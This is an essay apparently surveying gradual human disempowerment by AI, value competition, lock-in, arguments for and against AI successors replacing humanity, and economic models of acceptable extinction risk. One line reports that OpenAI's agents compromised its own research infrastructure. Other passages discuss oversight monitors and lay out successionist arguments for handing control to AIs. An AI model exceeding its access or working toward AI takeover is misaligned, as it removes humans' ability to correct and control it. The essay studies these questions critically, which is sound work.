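In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming far more capable. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them by buying, voting and arguing, and partly because they have always needed people to run them. As AI does more of the work, these systems need people less, and people become less able to steer them.

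Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people buy 90 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000, but most of it is data centres, power stations and machines that automated firms order from one another, and people buy only 100 units. People are a little richer, but their share of demand has fallen from nine-tenths to one-tenth, so firms have much less reason to care what they want. If people need the same land or electricity as a data centre, its owner can outbid them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does faster and more cheaply will lose customers to one that doesn't.

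Culture has been protected in a different way, because ideas used to spread only through people. An idea that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas whether or not the people who hear them flourish. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will take over much of the work of creating culture, and that culture will then drift away from what is good for people.

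Governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces did not fire on them. Governments also depend on people for money. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions make up about half of tax revenue. A government that funded itself by taxing AI companies and used machines as its police could ignore strikes and marches.

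People normally use one of these systems to correct another. Voters restrain companies, for example, and journalists expose officials. Kulveit and colleagues think all three could fail together, because firms that no longer need people could use their wealth to change laws and public opinion in their own favour. People might then lose control permanently, which they argue would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody planned it.

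Pensioners are a good counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote and own property. If AI replaced everyone's work, votes and shares in AI companies might protect people just as well. But today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes and property rights would still protect people under a government that needed no one's cooperation. Many people also own almost nothing, so a fall in wages would hurt them long before they received any dividends.

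Oil states offer some evidence, since their governments can live off oil without taxing their citizens much. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. In a 2011 article, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive if they are in place before a government stops depending on its citizens for money.

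AI could also give people more influence. A voter with a good AI adviser could find out in a minute what a 900-page bill would do to her family. Such advisers would help people notice what was happening, but that is not always enough to change it. A hundred million people can each understand that automated firms are weakening their position and still buy from those firms because their products are cheapest.

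Kulveit and colleagues make a convincing case that people's bargaining power would fall, and a weaker one that it would never recover. Much depends on how fast it falls. If wages fell from half of national income to a twentieth over fifty years, voters would have a dozen elections to respond, but they may have only one if it happened in five years.

An assessor can track the share of national income that people receive and how much public revenue would remain if wages halved. An assessor can also track how many soldiers and officials would have to cooperate before a government could carry out a hated order, and what share of important decisions a person reviews. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Raj reports that automatic monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of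 them on to people. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but with the same ratio in a court or a ministry, people would decide very little.

### When values compete

People who kept their votes and property could still lose the long-run future to rivals who wanted only more resources. Bostrom described how this might happen in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined software minds that can replace parts of themselves with standard modules that do each job better. If they keep doing so, they may end up extremely productive but unable to feel anything.

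In another of Bostrom's scenarios, joy disappears because it no longer gives a competitive advantage. Humour, music and play may have evolved partly as ways to show off health and intelligence to mates and allies. Agents that could inspect one another's abilities directly would gain nothing from such displays, and those that gave them up would have more resources to invest. A civilisation like this could be worth little more, in terms of welfare, than the unfeeling machines of future D.

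In a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the same worry, asking whether good values can compete in the long run with whatever values are best at competing. The problem could arise even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, as long as some owners wanted only to expand.

A small difference in growth rates can eventually leave one group with almost all resources. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends some of its income on beauty and happy lives and grows by 2%. The second group's share of their combined resources falls to 27% after a century, less than 1% after 500 years, and about 0.006% after a thousand years.

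Whether this is a disaster depends on how we measure value. After 500 years the second group has about 20,000 times as much as it started with, and its members may live wonderfully. If only conscious lives count and no one in the first group is conscious, welfare per life could be excellent, but total welfare would be a tiny fraction of what it could have been, because the first group controls nearly everything and produces nothing of value.

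The best reply is that a group that cares about happiness can expand as fast as its rivals if it waits until there is nothing left to claim before turning its resources into happy lives. Carl Shulman made this argument in a 2012 blog post, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading". If settling a galaxy takes ten million years and the galaxy can then support life for ten billion more, waiting until the end uses up only about 0.1% of the available time.

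Christiano named a general version of this idea the "strategy-stealing assumption" in 2019. The assumption is that people could follow a plan similar to whatever plan an AI with alien aims might use to gain long-run influence, and would end up with influence roughly in proportion to what they started with. He also listed many ways it could be false.

Some good things can't be postponed. Parents can't put off their children's childhood until after the galaxy is settled, and a society that strips the Earth to build spacecraft can't get the same forests back. A decent group will also refuse some ways of winning, so it will fall behind if the fastest way to expand involves conquest, fraud or the mass production of miserable workers.

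Patience also doesn't help if the race never ends. Where attack is easier than defence, each group may have to put all its resources into weapons for as long as it has neighbours. Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) models colonists racing one another through space. Competition can push them to use up the resources of each place they reach to get to the next one sooner. To keep up, a patient group would have to use up the resources it had hoped to enjoy later.

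The group must also remember why it is waiting. If 1% of its members in each generation stop caring about the original plan, only 13% still care after 200 generations. Those who no longer care never have to stop expanding, so selection favours them within the group as well.

Machines may also make copying harder. An AI can easily count the star systems it has claimed, but it is much harder to check whether it has made something beautiful or a life worth living. If AI improves fastest at tasks with checkable results, as Cunningham and colleagues expect in the near term, it will serve owners with simple aims better than owners with complicated ones. Owners with simple aims who are indifferent to suffering may also threaten to cause it, because rivals who care about suffering will make concessions to prevent it.

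Patience therefore works best for a few large groups with secure borders, similar technology and successors they can trust, and much less well for mortal people in an open race. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could reliably control where evolution leads. Enforceable limits on expansion might provide some of that control with less central power.

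Early signs that competition was selecting against caution would probably appear in business. Anthropic says it devoted about 6% of the computing power for its AI research to safety during one week in July. A rival that devoted none to safety could put about 6% more into capabilities. One sign would be companies cutting their safety research whenever a competitor caught up with them.

An assessor should also find out where the effort goes when someone limits work on an AI system. In August OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. OpenAI reports that increased work on other models offset about 85% of that fall. Limits on one system may mainly move the work to another, so they need to cover likely substitutes as well.

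### When early choices last

An authority strong enough to end a ruinous race would also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. In his 2025 Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues against a common view that makes such permanence seem unlikely. On that view, nothing people do now, short of causing extinction, will matter in a million years, because later events will erase the effects.

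History seems to support the common view, since every empire so far has fallen or changed beyond recognition. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, subjects rebel, neighbours invade and inventions upset the balance of power. Advanced AI could weaken all of these causes of change. An AI system does not grow old, and its owners can copy its instructions exactly. Automated police do not join a rebellion. A world government has no neighbours, and if defence is easier than attack across the distances between stars, whoever settles a star system first may keep it. Once technology reaches saturation, no new inventions can upset the balance of power.

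Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman concluded in a 2022 report on AI and lock-in that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years or more, and to build institutions that pursue them. Error correction is part of the reason. Suppose a government keeps eleven copies of its constitution, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and once a year restores them all to match the majority. The constitution changes by accident only if at least six copies fail in the same way in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of this over a million years is less than one in a thousand.

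That calculation covers copying errors but not mistakes in the original, which all eleven copies would share. It also assumes AI that interprets and enforces instructions faithfully, which nobody has built. OpenAI discovered in July that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Showing that lock-in is possible does not show that anyone will achieve it.

MacAskill's argument doesn't require a perfect lock-in, though, because an early choice matters for the long run if it permanently changes the odds of a good future. For example, a treaty that gave each star to whoever reached it first could determine for a very long time who got to decide what happened there, even without dictating their choices.

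Speed matters because people take time to correct moral mistakes. British campaigners founded their committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire 46 years later, in 1833. Suppose that a similar mistake exists today and will also take 46 years to correct, and that technology will allow governments to make their values permanent in 60 years. People would then correct the mistake in time. But if AI makes technology advance three times as fast and moral argument doesn't speed up, governments could make their values permanent after 20 years, before people have corrected the mistake.

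A uniform advance would not cause this problem, because it would bring the moral correction forward too, but AI-driven progress is unlikely to be uniform. Cunningham and colleagues warn that laws, regulators and democratic procedures might lag behind a rapid acceleration, and that the acceleration might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. Longer lives would greatly benefit the people who lived them, but could slow correction further, because moral views have often changed through one generation replacing another.

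AI might speed up reflection as well. It could find flaws in arguments, predict the effects of a law, or help people understand opponents they would never meet. This would help only if people used AI to test their opinions. If its answers mainly repeated what they, or the company that trained it, already believed, their views would become harder to change.

More time would be most valuable if people used it to move towards better values, but in *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would. In their view, people would need to agree widely on the right values and also care enough to act on them. Some may not want to follow a moral argument wherever it leads, and others may start from such different assumptions that careful reflection takes them further apart. Present agreement may also owe a lot to circumstances. People who need one another's labour and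 trade have practical reasons to share norms of honesty and tolerance, and advanced AI could remove those reasons.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose that 99% of people care only about what happens in our own galaxy, while 1% want as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and lets the minority settle billions of other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want, even though they never agree.

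Such bargains can fail. If one person or government holds all the power, it has no need to bargain. If the majority finds the minority's way of life disgusting wherever it happens, living apart won't resolve the conflict. And if groups can gain by threatening to create what others hate most, they may destroy much of the value that trade would have produced. Some early lock-in could therefore be useful, such as a lasting ban on these threats or a guarantee that minorities keep some power.

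Decisions about AI, space or political power are a warning sign if they have no expiry date and no procedure for amendment. It also matters who can change the core instructions of the most widely used AI systems, and whether one person could do it in secret. The gap between a company's best internal models and those available to everyone else is worth tracking too. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the recent speed-up at Anthropic are unreleased. If the gap grew from months to several years' worth of progress, the people who controlled the internal models could make lasting choices before anyone else could object.

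## Whether the lives and aims of AI successors count

How bad it would be for people to lose control of the future to AIs depends partly on what the AIs are like, since a civilisation of AIs might be full of happy lives or might contain no one who feels anything. In September 2025, staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an invitation-only symposium in New York about building an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) includes a conversation at the event with a researcher from a major AI company. He told her it was fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

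Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI successors to replace humans. Its critics separate it into two claims. The claim about control is that AIs should decide what happens instead of people. The claim about experience is that a world with only AIs, and no people or animals, could be as good as ours or better. Someone can accept either claim without the other. For example, incorruptible AI officials might govern a world of contented people, or people might stay in charge to the end, stop having children and leave everything to machines with rich inner lives. Even firm critics find the mildest form of the first claim reasonable, since officials who can't take bribes would be useful.

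### Four civilisations with the same technology

Imagine four AI civilisations that have each replaced humanity. Each consists of a trillion AIs, has settled the same stars and has the same technology. The last column uses the same 10-point welfare scale as before, with 0 as neutral.

| Civilisation | Experience | What its members pursue | Welfare per member per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | Conscious and happy | Friendship, discovery and music | 8 |
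| Suffering | Conscious and usually in pain | Friendship, discovery and music | −5 |
| Unconscious | None | Friendship, discovery and music, in outward behaviour only | 0 |
| Alien | Conscious and happy | Asteroids sorted by size | 8 |

Two futures could have indistinguishable power stations and spacecraft. To rank the futures, we have to ask whether anyone in them is conscious, whether their lives go well and whether their aims are good. We also have to ask whether humans agreed to the handover to AI, and whether it matters in itself that the successors aren't human. Writers on succession often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled.

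### Whether anyone is conscious

The flourishing civilisation and the unconscious one might look the same from outside, because both would produce songs about friendship. In his 2025 review *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon build systems that are conscious according to some leading theories but not others, and that nobody will be able to tell which theories are right.

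According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information when it makes that information available to many of its specialised parts at once. A suitably designed program could do that. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. The same data centre could therefore contain a great deal of conscious experience according to the first theory but almost none according to the second.

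In 2025, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed partly addressing this problem by listing the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checking how many a given AI has. In a 2023 report, many of the same researchers found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

Asking an AI whether it is conscious doesn't help much, because chatbots learn from human writing and would talk about feelings whether or not they had any. Companies also often train them to deny being conscious.

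Matthew Barnett, a co-author of the Mechanize essay claiming that the future of AI is already written, expects sophisticated minds will tend to be conscious. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he points out that octopuses and humans both seem conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, he argues, it probably isn't rare.

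This is some evidence, but octopuses and humans still share a lot that software lacks, including neurons and bodies that they must keep alive. Astral Codex Ten adds that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. An undecided assessor can assign a probability to the AI successors being conscious. At 50%, a civilisation that appears to flourish has an expected welfare of 4 per member, and one that appears to suffer has −2.5.

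### Whether their lives would go well

Conscious beings can have bad lives as well as good ones. Pain is widespread among animals, probably because it guides behaviour effectively. An AI that built a vast workforce without caring how the workers felt might use pain for the same reason. A commenter on Barnett's essay doubted that very intelligent minds would need something as crude as pain, but thought that fear and stress might still be useful to them.

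Human control would not necessarily prevent this. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that people must avoid both creating dangerous AIs and mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration, and that avoiding both would be extremely hard. The usual safety measures include confining a system, testing it in staged situations and retraining it to correct its goals. If the system is conscious, using these measures on it may be wrong in the way that using them on a person would be.

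Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a machine through trial, error and reward), draws a stronger conclusion. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves and that humans should not resist their rise.

Christiano accepts the concern for AI welfare but denies that it supports handing control to AIs. He distinguishes an AI that deserves kindness from one that would do good things with power. A four-year-old, for example, deserves her parents' care even though she can't be trusted to drive. He also worries that companies will be able to make AIs that seem more lovable than people. If anyone who questioned such an AI's fitness to rule seemed cruel, people would find it hard to choose the AIs that deserved their trust.

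### Whether their aims are good

Christiano thinks people who are relaxed about AI's aims tend to see AI as humanity's child. He replies that it could just as well resemble a company, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, still doing some distorted version of maximising profit.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor has to be worth more than 90. In 2018 he guessed that unaligned AIs would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, but said further thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%.

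An average of 25 could mean that every unaligned AI is worth 25, or that one in four is worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing. In the second case, people would gain enormously by learning to tell them apart. This helps explain why Christiano thought the question of which AIs make good successors might be the most important in moral philosophy.

Christiano is fairly confident that some unaligned AIs would qualify as good successors. His example is a simulation of evolution that eventually produces a civilisation like ours. He appeals to the golden rule, since people in that civilisation's position would want someone to give them a chance. Before handing over control, the simulators could test whether the civilisation would be equally generous to others. Christiano knows that nobody could build an AI this way in practice. One reader objected that anyone willing to trust such a civilisation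 must already expect it to share their values, so it would be aligned in the sense that matters. That seems right, but it means that an AI could have good aims without taking instructions from people.

Barnett goes further and argues that, for someone who wants the greatest total welfare, making AIs share human preferences may be roughly neutral. A civilisation of paperclip-makers could be conscious and enjoy making paperclips. He sees no great moral difference between an AI's desire for a paperclip and a person's desire for a luxury watch, since satisfying either could make someone happy. He also thinks AIs trained on human writing would absorb many human ideas about what is good. Human control, he argues, would not put utilitarians in charge, because most people spend their money on themselves and their families and rarely try to fill the universe with happy lives.

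A commenter, Ryan, replied that anyone who deliberately created good lives could create far more of them, with the same computing power, than ordinary consumption would produce as a by-product. A small number of altruists could therefore matter more than everyone else. Barnett answered that an AI that gives itself intense pleasure for selfish reasons adds just as much welfare. Ryan responded that selfish AIs might have little interest in making more minds, so far fewer minds would exist to enjoy anything.

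Another commenter, Rohin, used a toy model to explain why he would prefer aligned AI. Suppose there are a million possible values and humanity holds a thousand of them, one of which is Rohin's. An aligned AI then gives Rohin's value a weight of one in a thousand. If an unaligned AI holds a thousand values picked at random from the million, it probably doesn't hold Rohin's, and the expected weight of his value is one in a million.

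The thousandfold gap depends on the random choice. If half of the unaligned AI's values came from the human thousand, perhaps because it had learned from human books, the expected weight of Rohin's values would be one in two thousand, half as much as under an aligned AI. Barnett also pointed out that human values change between generations, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin replied that he still shared much more background with future people than with an AI. Barnett makes a good case that an unaligned future need not be worthless, but he would need evidence that nobody has yet about AIs' experiences and aims to show that it would be as good as an aligned one.

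Hanson worries less than most people about aims that differ from ours. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepts that competition will keep changing his descendants' values, and he considers modest change good enough. For example, people might become so used to communicating by text that most lose interest in music. He thinks this would be no great tragedy, and that preventing it would certainly not justify the risk of putting a single AI in charge of the galaxy. He discusses descendants in general in that post, without saying whether they include AIs, though he has taken a similar attitude to AI elsewhere.

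Hanson's evidence is that competition has shaped brains for at least half a billion years, and that most lives in that time seem to have been worth living. Someone who thinks most wild animals suffer will disagree with the second claim. The evidence also comes entirely from creatures that evolved to feel pleasure and pain, so it is little help in predicting whether competition among machines would preserve feeling at all. Giving up music is also a much smaller change than caring only about the order of asteroids.

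### Whether humans agreed

Sutton thinks succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organisation can make humanity act as one, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He counts technologically enhanced humans as possible successors too.

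The last step is the least certain. Humans did gain power over chimpanzees, but within human societies very clever people often work for less clever ones who own the company. A much larger gap in intelligence might make ownership irrelevant, but this is untested. Even if Sutton is right about all four steps, they show only who will have power, not whether the powerful will use it well. He acknowledges that bad outcomes are possible.

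Sutton encourages people to be proud of the coming of AI successors. He sees it as the start of a new stage in the history of the universe, in which intelligent beings design their successors instead of reproducing without understanding how their own minds work. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would be comfortable handing them the future. When Sutton said he was open to change because the present is "pretty bad", Patel answered that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s would have had good reason to ask what kind.

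Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he also calls for decentralised cooperation instead of centralised control based on fear. But a change that is both inevitable and voluntary is hard to imagine. If one company can start a handover that eight billion other people can't stop, most of them have not agreed to it. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would require force or trickery.

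Astral Codex Ten describes a gentler possibility. AIs and cyborgs leave to settle the galaxy, while most humans stay on Earth or gradually die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to human partners. Nobody uses force and everyone gets what they individually choose, but no one chooses the end of humanity. It is unclear whether that counts as consent, because individual choices can add up to a result that most people would vote to prevent, as when drivers create a traffic jam.

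The same post is sceptical that enhanced humans would be a lasting compromise. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers playing alone. After that, the human no longer added anything. Someone who merged with an AI might soon have nothing to add either.

Some critics of successionism say that people may defend their place in the world without proving that they deserve it. One reader replied that the same permission would cover the founders of AI companies, and eventually the AIs, so whoever was strongest would get their way. This reply fails in the case of conquest, because a right to defend your own house doesn't include a right to take your neighbour's. It is stronger if AIs take over gradually, by buying the houses one at a time at prices the owners accept.

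### Whether it matters that they are not human

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the New York symposium and coined the term "worthy successor". In his talk he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss no human could imagine, he saw little reason to insist that humanity keep carrying it. Faggella says in *Joscha Bach* that he hosts a series of interviews about which posthuman minds would deserve to steer the future.

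Most AIs would fail Faggella's test. A worthy successor must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, an ability to keep developing itself and discovering new powers and kinds of experience. It need not be a single machine, and it can include people. In Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith*, for example, the "successor" is a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reason to reject a successor that feels nothing, however impressive its achievements. It is a weaker reason to reject a conscious one, which would be valuable to itself just as humans are. Samuel also admits that people have never been a fixed type. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, for example, and she thinks a humanism that only defends people as they are now gives us no way to decide which further changes to accept.

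In another critic's parable, a stranger offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that provide more of whatever people like about forests, such as greenness and birdsong. A walker who refuses may be unable to list everything she would lose, but she can be fairly sure that the stranger's list is incomplete. Similarly, if someone builds a machine to maximise their definition of love, that definition is probably incomplete, even if nobody can list everything it leaves out.

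Several readers thought the parable made the replacement too easy to reject, since plastic plants are obviously worse. One asked people to imagine a better forest, with trees as tall as redwoods, walkways between the branches, more animals and no mosquitoes. Loggers have cut down more than 99% of the original forest in the eastern United States, so most of the forests that people there want to protect are already replacements. If we would welcome the better forest, the parable is a warning about incomplete definitions and leaves open whether a good successor is possible. But the comparison also understates what would be lost, because people, unlike trees, have plans that their replacement would end.

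Another reader felt no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and expected neither to share his values. Barnett thinks preferring our own species for its own sake is a form of discrimination. But one defence of continuity doesn't depend on species. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when we could replace it with something slightly better. Most people feel this way about a friend. This reason might not outweigh an enormous gain, and it would apply equally to a valuable AI civilisation that already existed.

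### Why the idea appeals to people

Kulveit mainly asks why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good. They can relieve the discomfort of this conflict by believing that humanity's replacement would be heroic, or at least inevitable. On a podcast with Illing, Samuel adds that the idea borrows from old religious hopes of salvation and transcendence.

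One reader objected that Kulveit should have answered successionists' arguments before explaining their psychology, and that someone could write almost the same essay about people who worry about AI. Both points are fair. A comforting belief can be true, so the comfort it gives is only a reason to recheck the argument for it.

Kulveit is more persuasive when he says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then move to the bolder claim that whatever happens by default will be good. Neither Faggella's two traits nor Christiano's definition supports the bolder claim, because each would rule out many of the AIs that companies could build.

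He also warns against mistaking persuasion for moral insight. Some chatbots have already led people to depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. Better systems will be more convincing, whether or not they are conscious.

### How each position ranks the four

None of these writers ranked the four civilisations, so the table applies what they have said to them.

| Position | Likely ranking |
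|---|---|
| Barnett, counting happiness | Flourishing and alien tie for first, then unconscious, then suffering |
| Barnett, counting satisfied preferences | Unconscious can tie with flourishing and alien if its machines have preferences and satisfy them. Suffering is last if its members want the pain to stop |
| Faggella | Flourishing is first if it keeps developing. Unconscious fails, and alien fails too if it never does anything new |
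| Hanson | Flourishing is first, and alien is lower because its values have changed so much |
| Christiano | Flourishing is first, and the rest depend on what they do next |
| Sutton | His argument gives no ranking, but he would want the change to have been voluntary |
| Astral Codex Ten | Flourishing is acceptable if it did not take over by force, and unconscious may be a total loss |
| Kulveit | None is acceptable if it took over by force or trickery |
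| Samuel | Unconscious has no value to anyone, and all four lose what humans valued in themselves |
| Only humans and animals can have experiences that matter | All four tie at zero |

The suffering civilisation passes Faggella's test on both traits if its members keep developing and finding new kinds of experience, even though most of those experiences are horrible. His talk of bliss suggests that he wouldn't welcome such a civilisation, but his test would need a further requirement to exclude it.

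Someone who emphasises aims, as Christiano does, could also rank the suffering civilisation above the happy alien one. Members of the suffering civilisation want friendship and music, so they might eventually find a way to end their pain. The aliens are happy now, but they may give up happiness if they can ever sort asteroids better without it.

Further technological progress doesn't help to choose between these rankings. If new technology let all four civilisations support ten times as many members with the same welfare per member, total welfare would rise from 8 trillion to 80 trillion a year in the flourishing and alien civilisations, stay at zero in the unconscious one, and fall from −5 trillion to −50 trillion in the suffering one.

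### Keeping the choice open

A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that someone neutral about alignment should still support it, because humans who keep control can hand it to AIs later if AIs turn out to deserve it. Christiano prefers aligned AI for the same reason. Kulveit adds that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, before they decide. Barnett replied that waiting isn't neutral, because it favours human values, and that people alive now will grow old and die in the meantime.

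Suppose, for illustration, that a future under human control is worth 60, and that a particular AI civilisation is equally likely to be flourishing, worth 100, or unconscious, worth 0. Handing over control now is worth 50 on average, and never handing over is worth 60. If people wait, find out which it is and hand over only to a flourishing civilisation, the average rises to 80, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

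That gain disappears if nobody ever learns how to detect consciousness, or if people refuse to hand over to the AI no matter what they learn. In either case, waiting is worth only 60. If the AI is so charming that people hand over without good evidence, the figure falls back to 50.

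## Weighing a delay with numbers

Waiting can help if people learn something useful in the meantime, but some people lose out because of the delay. Economists and philosophers have tried to quantify both the gains and the losses. Their views on how much risk people should accept for the sake of AI range from almost none to a 97% chance that everyone dies, and most of this variation comes from a few assumptions.

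### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether a philanthropist should pay to make scientific institutions work better. He counts the past gains in income and health from science and finds that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this against a "time of perils", which begins when biology lets small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Faster science makes both the benefits and the perils come sooner.

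If the perils cannot end civilisation, science stays worthwhile in his model as long as they raise annual mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points, or about 12 million extra deaths a year at today's population. His estimates of the danger come from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts on the risks. The table gives each group's median estimate, after weeks of debate, of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

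| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Between 2030 and 2050, the experts' figure rises by about 0.34 points a year. At that rate, such pandemics would have to kill an average of 44% of humanity each to add 0.15% to annual mortality. The superforecasters' figure rises by only about 0.06 points a year, so the pandemics wouldn't add 0.15% even if each one killed everyone. In this model, ordinary disasters therefore don't outweigh the benefits of science.

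The risk of extinction can outweigh the benefits of faster science. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply 140 times as much annual extinction risk as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' forecasts make faster science a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. If that limit rises in proportion as the risk falls, it would be around 14,000 years under the superforecasters' forecasts. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but someone who expects humanity to last a million years could still oppose faster science under either forecast.

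The result can also reverse in favour of speed if science eventually makes the perils manageable, because faster progress then shortens the time people spend in them, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. But companies now develop AI largely outside the universities that Clancy's philanthropist would help, so faster university biology might bring the weapons forward without bringing forward an AI-made defence. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that nobody could keep useful and harmful research apart for more than about a decade. Clancy answers that even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society.

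### How much risk extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In his simple model, each year of use permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He says he made up the risk figure.

Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is as bad as losing 6% of annual consumption. Running the AI adds 10% to consumption, so people should run it. As they get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption, and they should stop when the multiple reaches ten, because the risk then offsets the whole gain. If the risk is 2% a year, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more than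 the AI adds, so they should never run it.

How rich they get before stopping depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% total risk of extinction.

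Poorer people should accept more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only about 2.5 times their annual consumption. Even at a 2% annual risk of extinction, they would lose the equivalent of 5% of their consumption and gain 10%. The same AI could therefore be a good gamble for them but not for the average American, even though both face the same risk of extinction.

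In Jones's second model, people take the whole risk on the day they adopt AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction they should accept. Growth is 2% a year without AI, and people live 100 years on average unless AI halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
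| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. Longer lives justify much more risk, raising the acceptable level from about 5% to 29% when γ is 2.

Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if medicine doesn't improve, since extinction destroys more. But with better medicine and infinite consumption, it raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because many future generations would live longer too. In a simpler example, if the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, total welfare doubles, so a utilitarian should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

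That figure is a poor guide to a delay because it compares AI now with no AI ever. If people adopt AI a year later, future generations still get the longer lives. Jones himself notes that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of a pause to the model. An error in his original code made it miss the best answers. With the error corrected, pausing comes out best in some cases where it had not before.

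*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, comes closer to the cautious half of Jones's table. They imagine that AI irreversibly takes over society's main decisions. If the AI's goals match human flourishing, the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, which by their estimate has historically grown 20–30% a year. If its goals don't match, everyone may die, at once or later. With realistic attitudes to risk, a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to prevent even an unlikely extinction, and might refuse to build such an AI if some risk remained.

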